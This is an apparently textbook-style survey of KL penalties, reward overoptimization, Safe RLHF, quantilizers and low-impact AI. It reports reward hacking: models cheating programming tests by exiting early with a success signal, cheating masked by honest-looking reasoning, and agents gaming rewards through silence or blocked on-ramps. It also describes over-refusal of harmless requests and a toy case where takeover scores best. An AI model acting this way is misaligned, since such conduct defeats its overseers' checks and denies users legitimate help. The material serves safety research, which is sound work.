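Gao and colleagues then varied the KL penalty. At any given KL divergence, a penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. It made training settle at an earlier point on the same gold-score curve, as if the run had been stopped sooner. Because the penalty widened the gap between the two scores, they set it to zero in all their other experiments.

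This result fits the derivation above. Maximizing the penalized objective gives the highest proxy score available for a given KL divergence, and the objective doesn't include the gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that their result may depend heavily on the training settings, so it doesn't show that a penalty never helps.

They also caution against using KL divergence to compare different methods. In *best-of-n sampling*, a model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The KL divergence is then at most about

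ln n − (n − 1)/n,

or 5.9 nats for a thousand answers. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence than this for a similar improvement. A limit on KL is therefore not a limit on how much behavior changes, and if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, with huge overestimates that aren't rare enough, even a small divergence can hide very bad behavior.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that use no separate reward model, such as direct preference optimization. Gao and colleagues' formula fitted those results too. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites their work as its closest predecessor, but notes that they found no clear law for the effect of the amount of preference data.

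### Penalizing harm directly

A KL penalty makes no distinction between harmful and harmless changes. Developers who care about a particular harm can include it in the objective, which gives them a suppression target. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, asked people to judge helpfulness and harm separately. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, for example, a detailed answer is more helpful and a refusal is less harmful. The researchers trained a reward model r on the helpfulness judgments and a cost model c on the harm judgments, then set training to

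maximize E[r(y)] subject to E[c(y)] ≤ τ,

where τ is a limit that the developer chooses. In practice, training maximizes E[r(y)] − λE[c(y)]. The weight λ rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls once it is below.

Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of reward training with a KL penalty to Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot. On their test prompts, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human raters found the final model more helpful than the original.

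*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) writes the same objective with a KL penalty added. For a fixed λ, the derivation above still works with r(y) − λc(y) in place of r(y), so the best model is proportional to

π₀(y) exp([r(y) − λc(y)]/β).

This formula shows how setting the weight λ too high leads to *over-refusal*, in which a model turns down harmless requests. Suppose someone asks for the safe dose of a painkiller, and the starting model answers 90% of the time and refuses 10% of the time. The answer has a reward of 2, and the cost model gives it a small cost of 0.5 because misuse is possible. A refusal scores zero on both. With β = 1, the model answers 98% of the time if λ is 1, 31% of the time if λ is 10, and practically never if λ is 100.

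Dai and colleagues ran a similar comparison with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 5 and above made the model less harmful but also less helpful, while weights of 0.5 and below made it more helpful but more harmful. Even the moderate weights, 1 and 2, did worse than the adjustable weight. Over-refusal is a likely reason for the lost helpfulness, since the researchers note that a refusal can count as safe but be useless. But GPT-4 judged helpfulness by comparing answers with the original model's, which doesn't show how many of the worse answers were refusals.

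The adjustable weight lets training stop suppressing harm once it falls below the limit. By the third round the model was under the limit, and training mostly held harm at that level instead of pushing it lower. But the limit applies only to average harm, so many very safe answers can offset a few terrible ones. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes RAD, a 2026 successor that constrains the whole distribution of harm instead.

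### Why many reasoning models train without the penalty

In 2025, developers of reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, began to drop the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an influential training recipe, gives two reasons. Learning to reason at length requires moving far from the starting model, which the penalty discourages. The recipe also rewards correct final answers directly, so it doesn't need the imperfect reward model that developers worried the model in training would exploit.

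Experiments from that year disagree about the cost of dropping it:

- *APO* (2025), which trained models to reason about images, found that they learned faster without the penalty. Later in training their reasoning got worse, while the model with the penalty kept improving. They also did worse on general tests.
- *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) found little difference in accuracy on mathematics problems with a model of 1.7 billion parameters.
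- *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that a small β encouraged a model to exploit its reward with very short answers, some of them with no reasoning at all.

The length of training may explain part of the disagreement, since the harm in *APO* appeared only late.

By 2026 several leading recipes for agents that use tools no longer included the penalty. Lambert reports that the developers of GLM-5 removed it to speed up learning, and that Moonshot used neither a penalty nor a reference model from Kimi K2 through K3. For TMax, an agent that works in a computer terminal, he and his coauthors found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they set β to zero.

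These recipes still limit change, but relative to the copy of the model that generates the answers. That copy often lags slightly behind the one being updated, or runs on different software. If the two give a token probabilities that differ too much, the recipes leave that token out of the update. This keeps training stable from one step to the next but doesn't limit how far the model can drift from its starting point over thousands of steps.

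Reinforcement learning somewhat limits how much a model changes, because the model learns from answers it already gives. *RL's Razor*, a 2026 paper Lambert describes, found that reinforcement learning changes a model less, in KL divergence, than supervised fine-tuning does when both reach the same performance on a new task. The size of that change predicted how much the model forgot of what it could do before. In another study he cites, models learned to navigate streets using compass directions and then had to use left and right instead. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the changed task from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 1.3%.

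Reward training can still move a model far from its starting point, even if it moves it less than supervised fine-tuning does, and limiting forgetting doesn't protect against a faulty reward. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four open models at the UK AI Security Institute on programming problems that a model could also pass by cheating. One trick was to end the program early with a signal that everything had worked. The instructions described the tricks and asked the models not to use them. With β at 0, 0.005 or 0.02, all four models learned to cheat in most of the runs, although they generally learned faster with a lower β.

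These values are far smaller than those in the three-answer example. At β = 0.02, the formula for π* multiplies an answer's odds by e⁵⁰ for every extra point of reward, so even an extremely rare trick can become the most likely answer. A larger penalty might have prevented the cheating, but would also have slowed the learning of honest solutions.

The penalty may even have made the cheating harder to detect. In two runs that differed only in β, the model with the higher β more often worked on an honest solution in its visible reasoning and then cheated anyway. This may be because the reasoning has far more tokens than the trick, so keeping the reasoning ordinary reduces the penalty more. Golechha and colleagues don't claim a firm effect from so few runs.

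### Moving the reference during training

Some developers keep the penalty but update the model it refers to. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that the penalty stabilized long training runs and kept answers varied, but eventually outweighed the reward and stopped progress. The researchers therefore periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model in training. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which rewards shorter reasoning, does the same so that the model doesn't suddenly learn to stop early and forget how to reason.

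Training after each reset multiplies the probabilities by exp(r(y)/β) again. If training reaches its optimum every time, two rounds at β = 1 end at the same model as one round at β = 0.5. In the three-answer example, the exploiting answer would rise from 1% to 20% in the first round and to 85% in the second, even though neither round moved the model very far from that round's reference. When the reference moves, the penalty limits the change in each round, but the total change can keep growing.

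Resets can still work better than this calculation suggests. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared them with a fixed penalty and with one that weakened on a schedule chosen to have the same theoretical optimum. Resets gave the best gold scores for a given KL divergence. The paper attributes this to each new reference keeping the model near answers that the reward model scores accurately, which a weaker penalty toward the old reference doesn't do.

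### A defense against emergent misalignment

The penalty is also used outside reward training. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with hidden security flaws, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, such as by suggesting self-harm to someone who asks for everyday advice. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. This problem worries companies that let customers fine-tune their models, because the training data may look harmless.

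Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested a KL penalty toward the original, well-behaved model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four sets of subtly harmful answers and had another model judge the results. The table gives the share of misaligned answers without and with the penalty:

| Training data | General questions | Questions like the training data |
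|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% → 0.4% | 51.6% → 25.7% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% → 2.2% | 22.7% → 8.7% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% → 1.6% | 51.7% → 35.8% |
| Security advice | 26.3% → 2.0% | 16.8% → 6.6% |

The penalty removed at least 90% of the misbehavior on general questions, even though the researchers computed it only on the fine-tuning data. The starting model is a good reference here because the company wants to keep that model's behavior on general questions.

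The penalty also reduced what the model learned from the training data. The company might welcome that when the data is harmful, but it happened on harmless tasks too. In one, Kaczér and colleagues changed the meanings of arithmetic symbols, so that a plus sign might stand for multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30–38% accuracy on the altered versions, while the penalized model stayed at 0–1%. In a small test of reinforcement learning on mathematics, the penalty lowered accuracy from 90.7% to 87.7%. But on questions in Faroese, a language the model barely knew, accuracy was 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it. The penalty seems to interfere most when the new task contradicts what the starting model would do.

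Kaczér and colleagues got better overall results by mixing ordinary, harmless examples into the training data. They chose examples to which a misaligned model assigns much lower probability than an aligned one does. Adding 5% of these reduced emergent misalignment by 94% on average and still let the model learn the altered arithmetic. The method still uses the aligned model as a standard, but only on examples where aligned and misaligned behavior differ. The KL penalty may also protect only temporarily, since earlier work they cite found that misalignment spreads again after a little more training without the penalty.

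## How a model can misbehave badly while staying close to its reference

A KL penalty limits how far training moves a model, but KL divergence is an average over answers. A model that behaves normally 999 times out of 1,000 and does something extreme the other time can have a very small KL divergence from its starting model. Whether training rewards such a model depends on how high its rare answers can score.

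Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the errors in a proxy reward are heavy-tailed, some models can get arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting model, while being no more useful than it. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

### Heavy tails and light tails

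Let F(t) be the probability that an answer from the starting model scores above t. The scores are *heavy-tailed* if F(t) shrinks more slowly than every exponential, so that

e^(st) × F(t) → ∞ as t grows, for every s > 0.

Otherwise they are *light-tailed*. The normal distribution and the exponential distribution with F(t) = e^(−t) are both light-tailed, while a distribution with F(t) = 1/t² is heavy-tailed. A score above 100 would turn up once in 10,000 answers under 1/t², but only about once in 10⁴³ under the exponential.

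Suppose that F(t) = 1/t² for scores of 1 and above, which makes the average score 2. The starting model then scores above 1,000,000 with probability 10⁻¹². Now suppose a trained model does so with probability 0.001 and otherwise behaves exactly like the starting model. The KL divergence is

0.001 × ln(0.001/10⁻¹²) + 0.999 × ln[0.999/(1 − 10⁻¹²)] ≈ 0.0207 − 0.0010 ≈ 0.02 nats.

Each of the rare answers scores more than a million, so together they raise the average score by at least 1,000. Rarer and more extreme answers are an even better bargain:

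| Score exceeded | How often | Added to average score | KL from start (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 1 in 1,000 | at least 1,000 | 0.02 |
| 10⁸ | 1 in 10,000 | at least 10,000 | 0.003 |
| 10¹⁰ | 1 in 100,000 | at least 100,000 | 0.0003 |

The general proof works the same way. Raising the probability of scores above t from F(t) to p adds at most about p × ln(1/F(t)) nats of KL divergence from the reference and raises the average score by about p × t or more. With a heavy tail, ln(1/F(t)) grows more slowly than t, so as t increases, the added divergence becomes negligible next to the gain in average score.

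With the exponential distribution, ln(1/F(t)) equals t, so a large increase in the average requires a large divergence from the reference. Raising the average by 1,000 would take at least 993 nats, and a divergence of 0.02 nats could raise it by only about 0.21.

Kwa and colleagues show that the model becomes no more useful by writing the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is an answer's true usefulness and X is the error. If V is light-tailed, a small KL divergence can change its average only slightly, as in the exponential example. As the divergence approaches zero, average usefulness approaches the starting model's level, however high U becomes.

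This part of the result requires V to be light-tailed. If the harm from bad answers is heavy-tailed too, the same arithmetic applies to it, and a model very close to its reference could cause far more harm on average than the reference does.

### Would training find these models?

The theorem shows that such models exist, but training may not produce them. With a heavy-tailed reward, the formula for the best penalized model has no solution, because its constant Z is infinite for every β. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the KL divergence would both keep growing during training, in which case usefulness might grow too.

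They are more worried about training that holds the KL divergence at a fixed value, as the first team to use RLHF on language models did. A model can raise its average score by giving better answers, or by exploiting the reward more often or more severely. Once exploits account for most of the score, the model can raise its average further by making them more severe and letting its ordinary answers get worse.

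A developer can prevent the problem by capping the reward, but the cap may introduce its own error. For example, financial returns are heavy-tailed, so a trading agent with capped rewards would receive the same penalty for a huge loss as for an even larger one.

### The light-tailed case

Kwa and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result. If V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the average usefulness of the best penalized model grows without limit as β approaches zero. The formula for that model explains why. It multiplies the probability of each answer by

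exp(U/β) = exp(V/β) × exp(X/β).

If V and X are independent, the factor for X doesn't affect the distribution of V. Usefulness therefore rises just as it would with a perfect reward, as long as the tails are thin enough to keep Z finite.

Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate it. They give an example in which only moderately useful answers have scoring errors. The highest scores then go to moderately useful answers with large errors, so usefulness stops improving even though every tail is light.

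To see which case applies in practice, they looked at two open reward models, Starling, which has seven billion parameters, and a smaller one with 1.4 billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked approximately normal. Its scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were harder to interpret but were also consistent with a light tail.

Random samples contain few extreme scores, so they also ran an automated search for token sequences with high Starling scores. The best one scored 2.24, about 1.9 points above the chat model's usual score, but its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340. Changing the chat model to produce this sequence 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

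Light-tailed scores suggest that the errors are light-tailed but don't prove it, and a better search might find higher scores. The result also doesn't explain the decline in gold scores that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those reward models depended on usefulness, so that answers with large errors were also bad. If so, a KL penalty can fail even without heavy tails.

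Other researchers have also found that the effect of optimizing a measure depends on the tails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, where optimizing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, where it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines which form applies. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that the goal and the discrepancy are independent. In their formalization, dependence doesn't change the kind of effect when both are light-tailed. This result is more optimistic than Kwa and colleagues' example, although the two papers set up the problem differently.

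Current reward models still show the effect. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) used top-ranked reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model. Choosing the highest-scoring of n answers often stopped improving accuracy as n grew, and sometimes reduced it. The tails of the score distributions predicted the n at which accuracy would peak.

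### When the reference is itself an imitation

The KL penalty has another weakness, even when the reward is capped. The starting model is usually a language model trained to predict human text, so it is only an imitation of people whose behavior a developer might trust. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove that a model can stay close to the imitator while doing things those people would never do, even when rewards are limited to between 0 and 1.

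Part of the problem is that KL divergences don't add up the way distances do. Suppose a person never takes some action, and the imitator gives it a probability of 1% because it can't rule it out. The divergence of the person from the imitator is about 0.01 nats. A trained agent that matches the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the person.

The agent can also raise that 1%. Cohen and colleagues' argument has four steps:

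1. In a new situation, a careful imitator gives some probability to actions the person would never take, because it doesn't know enough to exclude them.
2. Training with rewards can find those actions and make them more likely.
3. Strategies that earn nearly the maximum reward are simple, in the sense that a short computer program can describe them.
4. A good imitator is especially reluctant to rule out simple behavior.

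To make this exact, they consider an ideal imitator that treats every computer program as a hypothesis about the person. A program's initial weight halves with every extra bit of length. For any program that predicts the person well, there is a variant that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event and then switches to maximizing reward. If the variant is Δ bits longer, its weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's. Past data cannot distinguish the two programs, because the event has never happened.

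An agent that waits for the event and then maximizes reward therefore has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most about Δ × ln 2 nats. If the variant took 100 extra bits, the divergence would be at most about 69 nats over the agent's whole remaining life. More training data helps only by using up the simple events that haven't happened yet, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this process is extremely slow.

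### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested the idea on Mixtral, a language model released in 2023, because no real system is an ideal imitator. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. A separate model scored how positive the student's replies sounded, and the agent received that score as its reward. Mixtral was also the reference, and the researchers capped the agent's KL divergence from it over a whole conversation at a fixed budget.

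With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty turn from the teacher tended to produce an empty turn from the student, which was scored as neutral and earned 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more turns. It used most of its budget at the start, because once a transcript contains several silent turns, Mixtral itself predicts more of them. With 10 nats, the agent was silent less consistently.

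GPT-3.5, as judge, rated the untrained Mixtral above the 20-nat agent in 88.7% of comparisons and above the 10-nat agent in 84.7%. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the 20-nat agent was silent an even larger share of the time. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total KL divergence rather than the average per token.

A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something the reference does in only one conversation out of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly answer a student with silence. If they are right, the agent was closer to Mixtral than to the people Mixtral imitates, but they are judging what the training text contains and did not count cases in it.

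The experiment supports most of the argument but not the third step. Silence is simple, but not because it maximizes the reward. A condescending teacher is also much less harmful than the catastrophe the theory allows.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is a more pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of the most plausible hypotheses about the person it imitates and gives each action its lowest probability under any of them. Suppose three actions have probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0 under one hypothesis, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 under another. The imitator takes them with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0, and asks a human for help with the remaining probability of 0.2.

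If the true description of the person is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does, so an agent within b nats of the imitator is also within b nats of the person. The set can be made large enough to include the true description with any desired probability below 1.

One drawback is that the agent sometimes stops to ask, although less and less over time. It may also miss good strategies that no human would try. Nobody knows how to build such an imitator efficiently, which is the main obstacle. Using several models in place of the full set might help, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend it where a catastrophe is possible, since the same possibility might be missing from all of them.

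### Measures that penalize rare extremes

Some alternatives to KL divergence are worse, such as *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to the same set of outcomes. Cohen and colleagues prove that, even if the reference is the trusted person, an agent limited by this distance makes only reward-maximizing actions more likely, which is the behavior the limit was meant to prevent.

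Stricter measures depend more heavily on π/π₀, the ratio of an answer's probabilities under the trained and starting models. The last column uses the model that scores above a million once in 1,000 answers:

| Measure | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | average of ln(π/π₀) over answers from π | 0.02 |
| Chi-squared (χ²) divergence | average of π/π₀ − 1 over answers from π | about 1,000,000 |
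| Largest ratio | maximum of π/π₀ | 1,000,000,000 |

If the χ² divergence from the starting model is limited, the average reward can change by at most √χ² times the standard deviation of the starting model's rewards. This doesn't help when the rewards have a tail of 1/t², because their standard deviation is infinite. A limit on the largest probability ratio still helps in that case, because if no answer becomes more than M times as likely and no reward is negative, the average reward can't exceed M times its starting value.

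Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) respond directly to Kwa and colleagues in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. They use the *Rényi divergence*, a family of measures that includes all three up to a logarithm, and prove that limiting it keeps the proxy reward finite for tails that shrink like exp(−t^θ), including heavy tails with θ below 1. A tail of 1/t² is heavier than any of these, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. In tests with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on a reward model, stronger Rényi penalties kept the proxy closer to a gold reward than a KL penalty did.

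### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent that limits the largest ratio directly. A *q-quantilizer* ranks the actions of a reference policy (a rule that gives each action a probability) by expected reward, then picks at random from the top share q. An action can therefore become at most 1/q times as likely as under the reference. If c(a) ≥ 0 is the hidden cost of action a, then

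expected cost = Σ π(a) c(a) ≤ Σ [π₀(a)/q] c(a) = (1/q) × the reference's expected cost.

A quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes at most 100 times the reference's expected harm, so a disaster that the reference causes once in a million decisions happens at most once in 10,000. Its KL divergence from the reference is at most ln 100, about 4.6 nats. A KL limit of 4.6 nats alone would allow the same disaster in up to 38% of decisions.

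The designer doesn't need to know what the hidden cost is. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Taylor also proved that quantilizing is optimal among strategies with the same limit on cost. But the agent gives up most of what a stronger search could find. If the chance of an answer scoring above t is 1/t², a 1% quantilizer averages 20, however high the best answers score.

MIRI lists several weaknesses of quantilizers. The guarantee depends strongly on the choice of reference, and a quantilizer that learns from an imitator inherits whatever probability the imitator gives to bad actions. Quantilizers also do poorly in repeated games. The factors multiply across repeated choices, so an agent making ten choices in a row, each with q = 0.1, could make a harmful sequence ten billion times as likely as it is under the reference.

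Carey (2019) showed in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that the guarantee requires a limit on how much the proxy can underestimate an action. Without one, hidden benefits might offset the reference's hidden harms, and the quantilizer might keep the harms and lose the benefits. If the hidden part of the reward has no limit in either direction, only copying the reference exactly is safe.

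Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, training them to imitate only the highest-scoring human demonstrations. On all three tasks, they beat agents that maximized the proxy. Compared with an agent that imitated every demonstration, a 1% quantilizer did much better at making a one-legged robot hop, but quantilizers did somewhat worse at driving a car up a hill and at video pinball. Pinball was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. Quantilizers may have done worse at it partly because they had too few examples, since the top 1% of the 380 recorded games would be fewer than four.

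*Anchored Decoding* (2026) enforces a similar limit on a language model's outputs to reduce copyright risk, much like the near access-free standard. The method divides the total allowance among the tokens and carries any unused share over to later ones. This keeps the factors from multiplying without limit within one output.

### Staying close in the situations an agent reaches

Comparing an agent's individual actions with those of the reference policy can miss harm that builds up over many actions. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, describe an insulin-dosing program whose proxy reward includes the cost of the drug. Giving slightly less insulin each time barely changes the distribution of actions, but it eventually leaves the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. They therefore compare how often the agent and the reference policy visit each state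 and take each action there.

Their guarantee assumes that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r > 0 in the situations the reference policy visits. Measure both gains over the reference in standard deviations. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)],

where χ² compares the visit frequencies. With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 1.25, the true reward rises by at least 0.41. With χ² = 4, the bound is −0.25, so the agent may have become worse than the reference.

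They tested the penalty in five environments. In the traffic simulation, an agent rewarded for average speed blocked the on-ramps so that cars already on the highway could move freely. The table gives the true reward, where higher is better:

| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Blood sugar (thousands) | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
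| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested |

For a chatbot that gives a single answer, penalizing actions is equivalent to penalizing visited states, so the last column compares only χ² with KL. The difference between them is smaller than the variation between training runs.

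Staying close to the reference limits improvement more in some tasks than in others. The χ² penalty allowed about 85% of the possible improvement over the reference in the traffic and blood sugar tasks, but only 11% in the pandemic task, where good policies were apparently far from the reference. Laidlaw and colleagues report each method at the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. A designer who has only the proxy would have to guess that strength, although the χ² penalty worked over a wider range of strengths.

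Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider this guarantee weak in the worst case. They train the agent against the least favorable reward that still has correlation r with the proxy, which gives the bound

true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − proxy gain²).

In the example with χ² = 1.25, this raises the guaranteed improvement from 0.41 to 0.5. Across five environments, their agents had better worst-case rewards than agents trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method, and their results varied less when the correlation changed.

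Both bounds hold only if the agent avoids every state that the reference policy never visits. The correlation doesn't limit the true reward in those states, so it could be arbitrarily bad there. A designer who wants the agent to discover something new has to let it visit such states, where neither bound applies.

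## An AI that leaves the world as if it had never been switched on

A KL penalty or a quantilizer compares an AI's choices with those of a reference policy. A designer can also use a whole world as the reference, asking the AI to leave the world much as it would have been if the AI had never been switched on. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) develops this idea for AIs far more capable than people, which could reach an ordinary goal in a disastrous way. For example, an AI told to filter spam could do so by shutting down the internet.

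Designers usually list harms for the AI to avoid, but the list has to grow with the AI's abilities. A designer who has forbidden killing must next forbid imprisoning people, and then making them less happy or less free. According to *low impact*, an entry in the Alignment Forum's wiki, such a list is also more likely to fail once the AI can affect new things. A reference world covers harms nobody has thought of, because almost any disaster would make the world very different from the reference.

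### The penalty and the noisy wire

Armstrong and Levinstein give the AI the objective

U = u − μR,

where u scores the task, R measures the AI's impact and μ sets how much impact matters. The task score needs an upper limit that the AI can easily get close to, since otherwise a huge gain on the task could outweigh any penalty. In Armstrong's 2012 post *The mathematics of reduced impact*, an AI that makes paperclips gets no credit beyond the first thousand.

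The reference is the world in which the AI was never switched on. An AI that is certain it is running can't calculate ordinary probabilities conditional on that world, because it gives that world probability zero. The designers therefore send the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let X be the event that the signal gets through and ¬X the event that it doesn't. The AI can then compare the probabilities of future events given X with their probabilities given ¬X. These conditional probabilities don't depend on how likely X is, so the designers can make it almost certain that the AI will start.

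They also put the AI in a sealed box so that nobody outside can see whether it is running. Any difference between the two worlds should then come from the AI's decisions, not from people learning that it exists.

Armstrong and Levinstein point out that if the signal fails, the designers will probably try again, so the reference world would soon contain the same AI. If that AI would take over the world, taking over the world now would count as low impact. To avoid this, the AI would have to exclude later attempts from its reference world, and the paper only sketches how to do that.

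Later researchers mostly use a different reference, in which the AI is running but does nothing. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) note that the two references can differ because an AI's mere presence may change its surroundings.

### Describing the world with billions of variables

Comparing the two worlds atom by atom would be useless, since any action eventually moves atoms everywhere. Armstrong and Levinstein instead describe the world with millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Worlds that agree on all of them count as the same. If V_w is the list of values in world w, the penalty is

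R = max over w of |P(V_w|X) − P(V_w|¬X)|.

Suppose the only variable is whether the Shanghai index rises next year, and the probability of a rise is 50% without the AI and 51% with it. Then R is 0.01. If the AI planned to turn the exchange into a paperclip factory, the probability of a rise would fall to about zero and R would be about 0.5.

Nobody has to measure the variables, because the AI works with its own estimates. The definitions can also be crude. The stock price could be defined as whatever signal comes down a particular wire, as long as the definition is the same for both worlds. The AI's own electricity use would be a bad variable because it directly reveals whether the AI is on, but a whole country's electricity use might be fine.

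An AI that already controlled the world could set every variable to its expected value. The aim is therefore to have so many variables that the AI can't gain that much power without disturbing some of them first.

Taking the maximum works badly with so many variables, because each complete list of values is very improbable. Suppose the world would end up in one of 1,000 equally likely states without the AI, and in one of 1,000 entirely different, equally likely states with it. The largest difference in probability for any single state is only 0.001. An AI could therefore keep R low by making the damage unpredictable. The 2012 post suggests adding up the differences instead, which would give 2 here, the highest possible total. Armstrong and Levinstein say that "softer" versions of the maximum could also work.

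### The value of knowing whether the AI was on

Anyone trying to predict the future of a world with a powerful, unrestrained AI would want to know about the AI before anything else. If an AI has little impact, knowing whether it came on should be no more useful than knowing many other facts. To measure this, Armstrong and Levinstein take a large set 𝒰 of utility functions, each of which scores worlds by some standard, and a large set F of facts that are possible whether or not the AI is on. Then

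R = max over u′ in 𝒰 and S ⊂ F of |E(u′|S, X) − E(u′|S, ¬X)|,

where E is the expected score. The set 𝒰 should include something close to everything people care about, but no function that directly scores whether the AI is on.

The facts in S matter because effects can cancel in an average. Suppose two parties are equally likely to win an election, and an AI's plan would raise the country's income by 10% if one wins and lower it by 10% if the other does. Expected income is then the same with or without the AI, but if S includes the winner, it differs by 10% whichever party wins.

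### How much evidence an observer needs

If no trace remains of someone who lived in nineteenth-century London, that person probably had very little impact. Armstrong and Levinstein apply the same idea to an AI by imagining an ideal reasoner who examines the world, perhaps 50 years later, and tries to work out whether the AI was ever switched on. The reasoner might always succeed if given all the data, so they ask how much data it would need.

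Let g^ρ be a random sample containing a share ρ of all the data, and let b be what the reasoner knew beforehand. The paper defines R as the smallest ρ for which the AI expects

P(g^ρ|X, b) / P(g^ρ|¬X, b) > 10,

or expects the inverse ratio to exceed 10. The threshold of 10 is arbitrary.

Suppose the data consists of a million independent records. If an AI has transformed the world, each record might double the odds that the AI was on. Four records would multiply the odds by 16, so R would be 0.000004. If the AI has changed very little, each record might multiply the odds by only 1.00001. The reasoner would need about 230,000 records, and R would be 0.23.

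This R grows as impact shrinks, so putting it directly into U = u − μR would reward the AI for having more impact. The sign has to be reversed, for example by using 1 − ρ as the penalty. The two AIs would then have penalties of 0.999996 and 0.77, before multiplication by μ.

### Why KL divergence is infinite here

The KL divergence can't compare the full distributions over worlds, because each gives zero probability to something that is certain under the other. The signal's failure has a probability of 1 given ¬X and 0 given X, which contributes

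1 × ln(1/0) = ∞.

The divergence in the other direction is also infinite, so an AI that makes one paperclip and an AI that destroys the Earth would have the same penalty. Describing worlds only by variables that don't reveal X can avoid this. Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest other divergences that stay finite, but leave open whether they would work.

One option is to compare only the general shape of the two distributions, such as how spread out they are. An AI might then produce a world optimized for its own goal that happens to have the right statistics.

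### Good effects count as impact too

All these measures count a cure for cancer as a large impact, because it changes death rates, spending and much else. *Low impact* points out that an AI that had to cure cancer with as little impact as possible might even kill enough people to keep the death rate unchanged. Exempting all of the cure's effects would permit too much, since a cure made of self-replicating machines might consume the biosphere.

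A measure that ignores whether a change is good can also favor the worse of two plans. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose AI is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The reaction that releases the least waste may produce mostly poison, while another releases more waste, all of it harmless. Raising the penalty's weight, μ, eventually shuts the plant down without ever making the AI choose the harmless reaction.

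### There may be no safe setting

A designer could start with a very large μ, so that the AI does nothing, and lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that after a million steps of inactivity, the AI might go straight to dangerous behavior at the next step. Even modest help can have a large impact if people notice it, since reports of it could affect economic policy and the development of other AIs.

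In this invented example, the AI has three options:

| Action | u | R | U at μ = 2.1 | U at μ = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Give modest help | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.13 | −0.07 |
| Take over | 1 | 0.5 | −0.05 | 0.05 |

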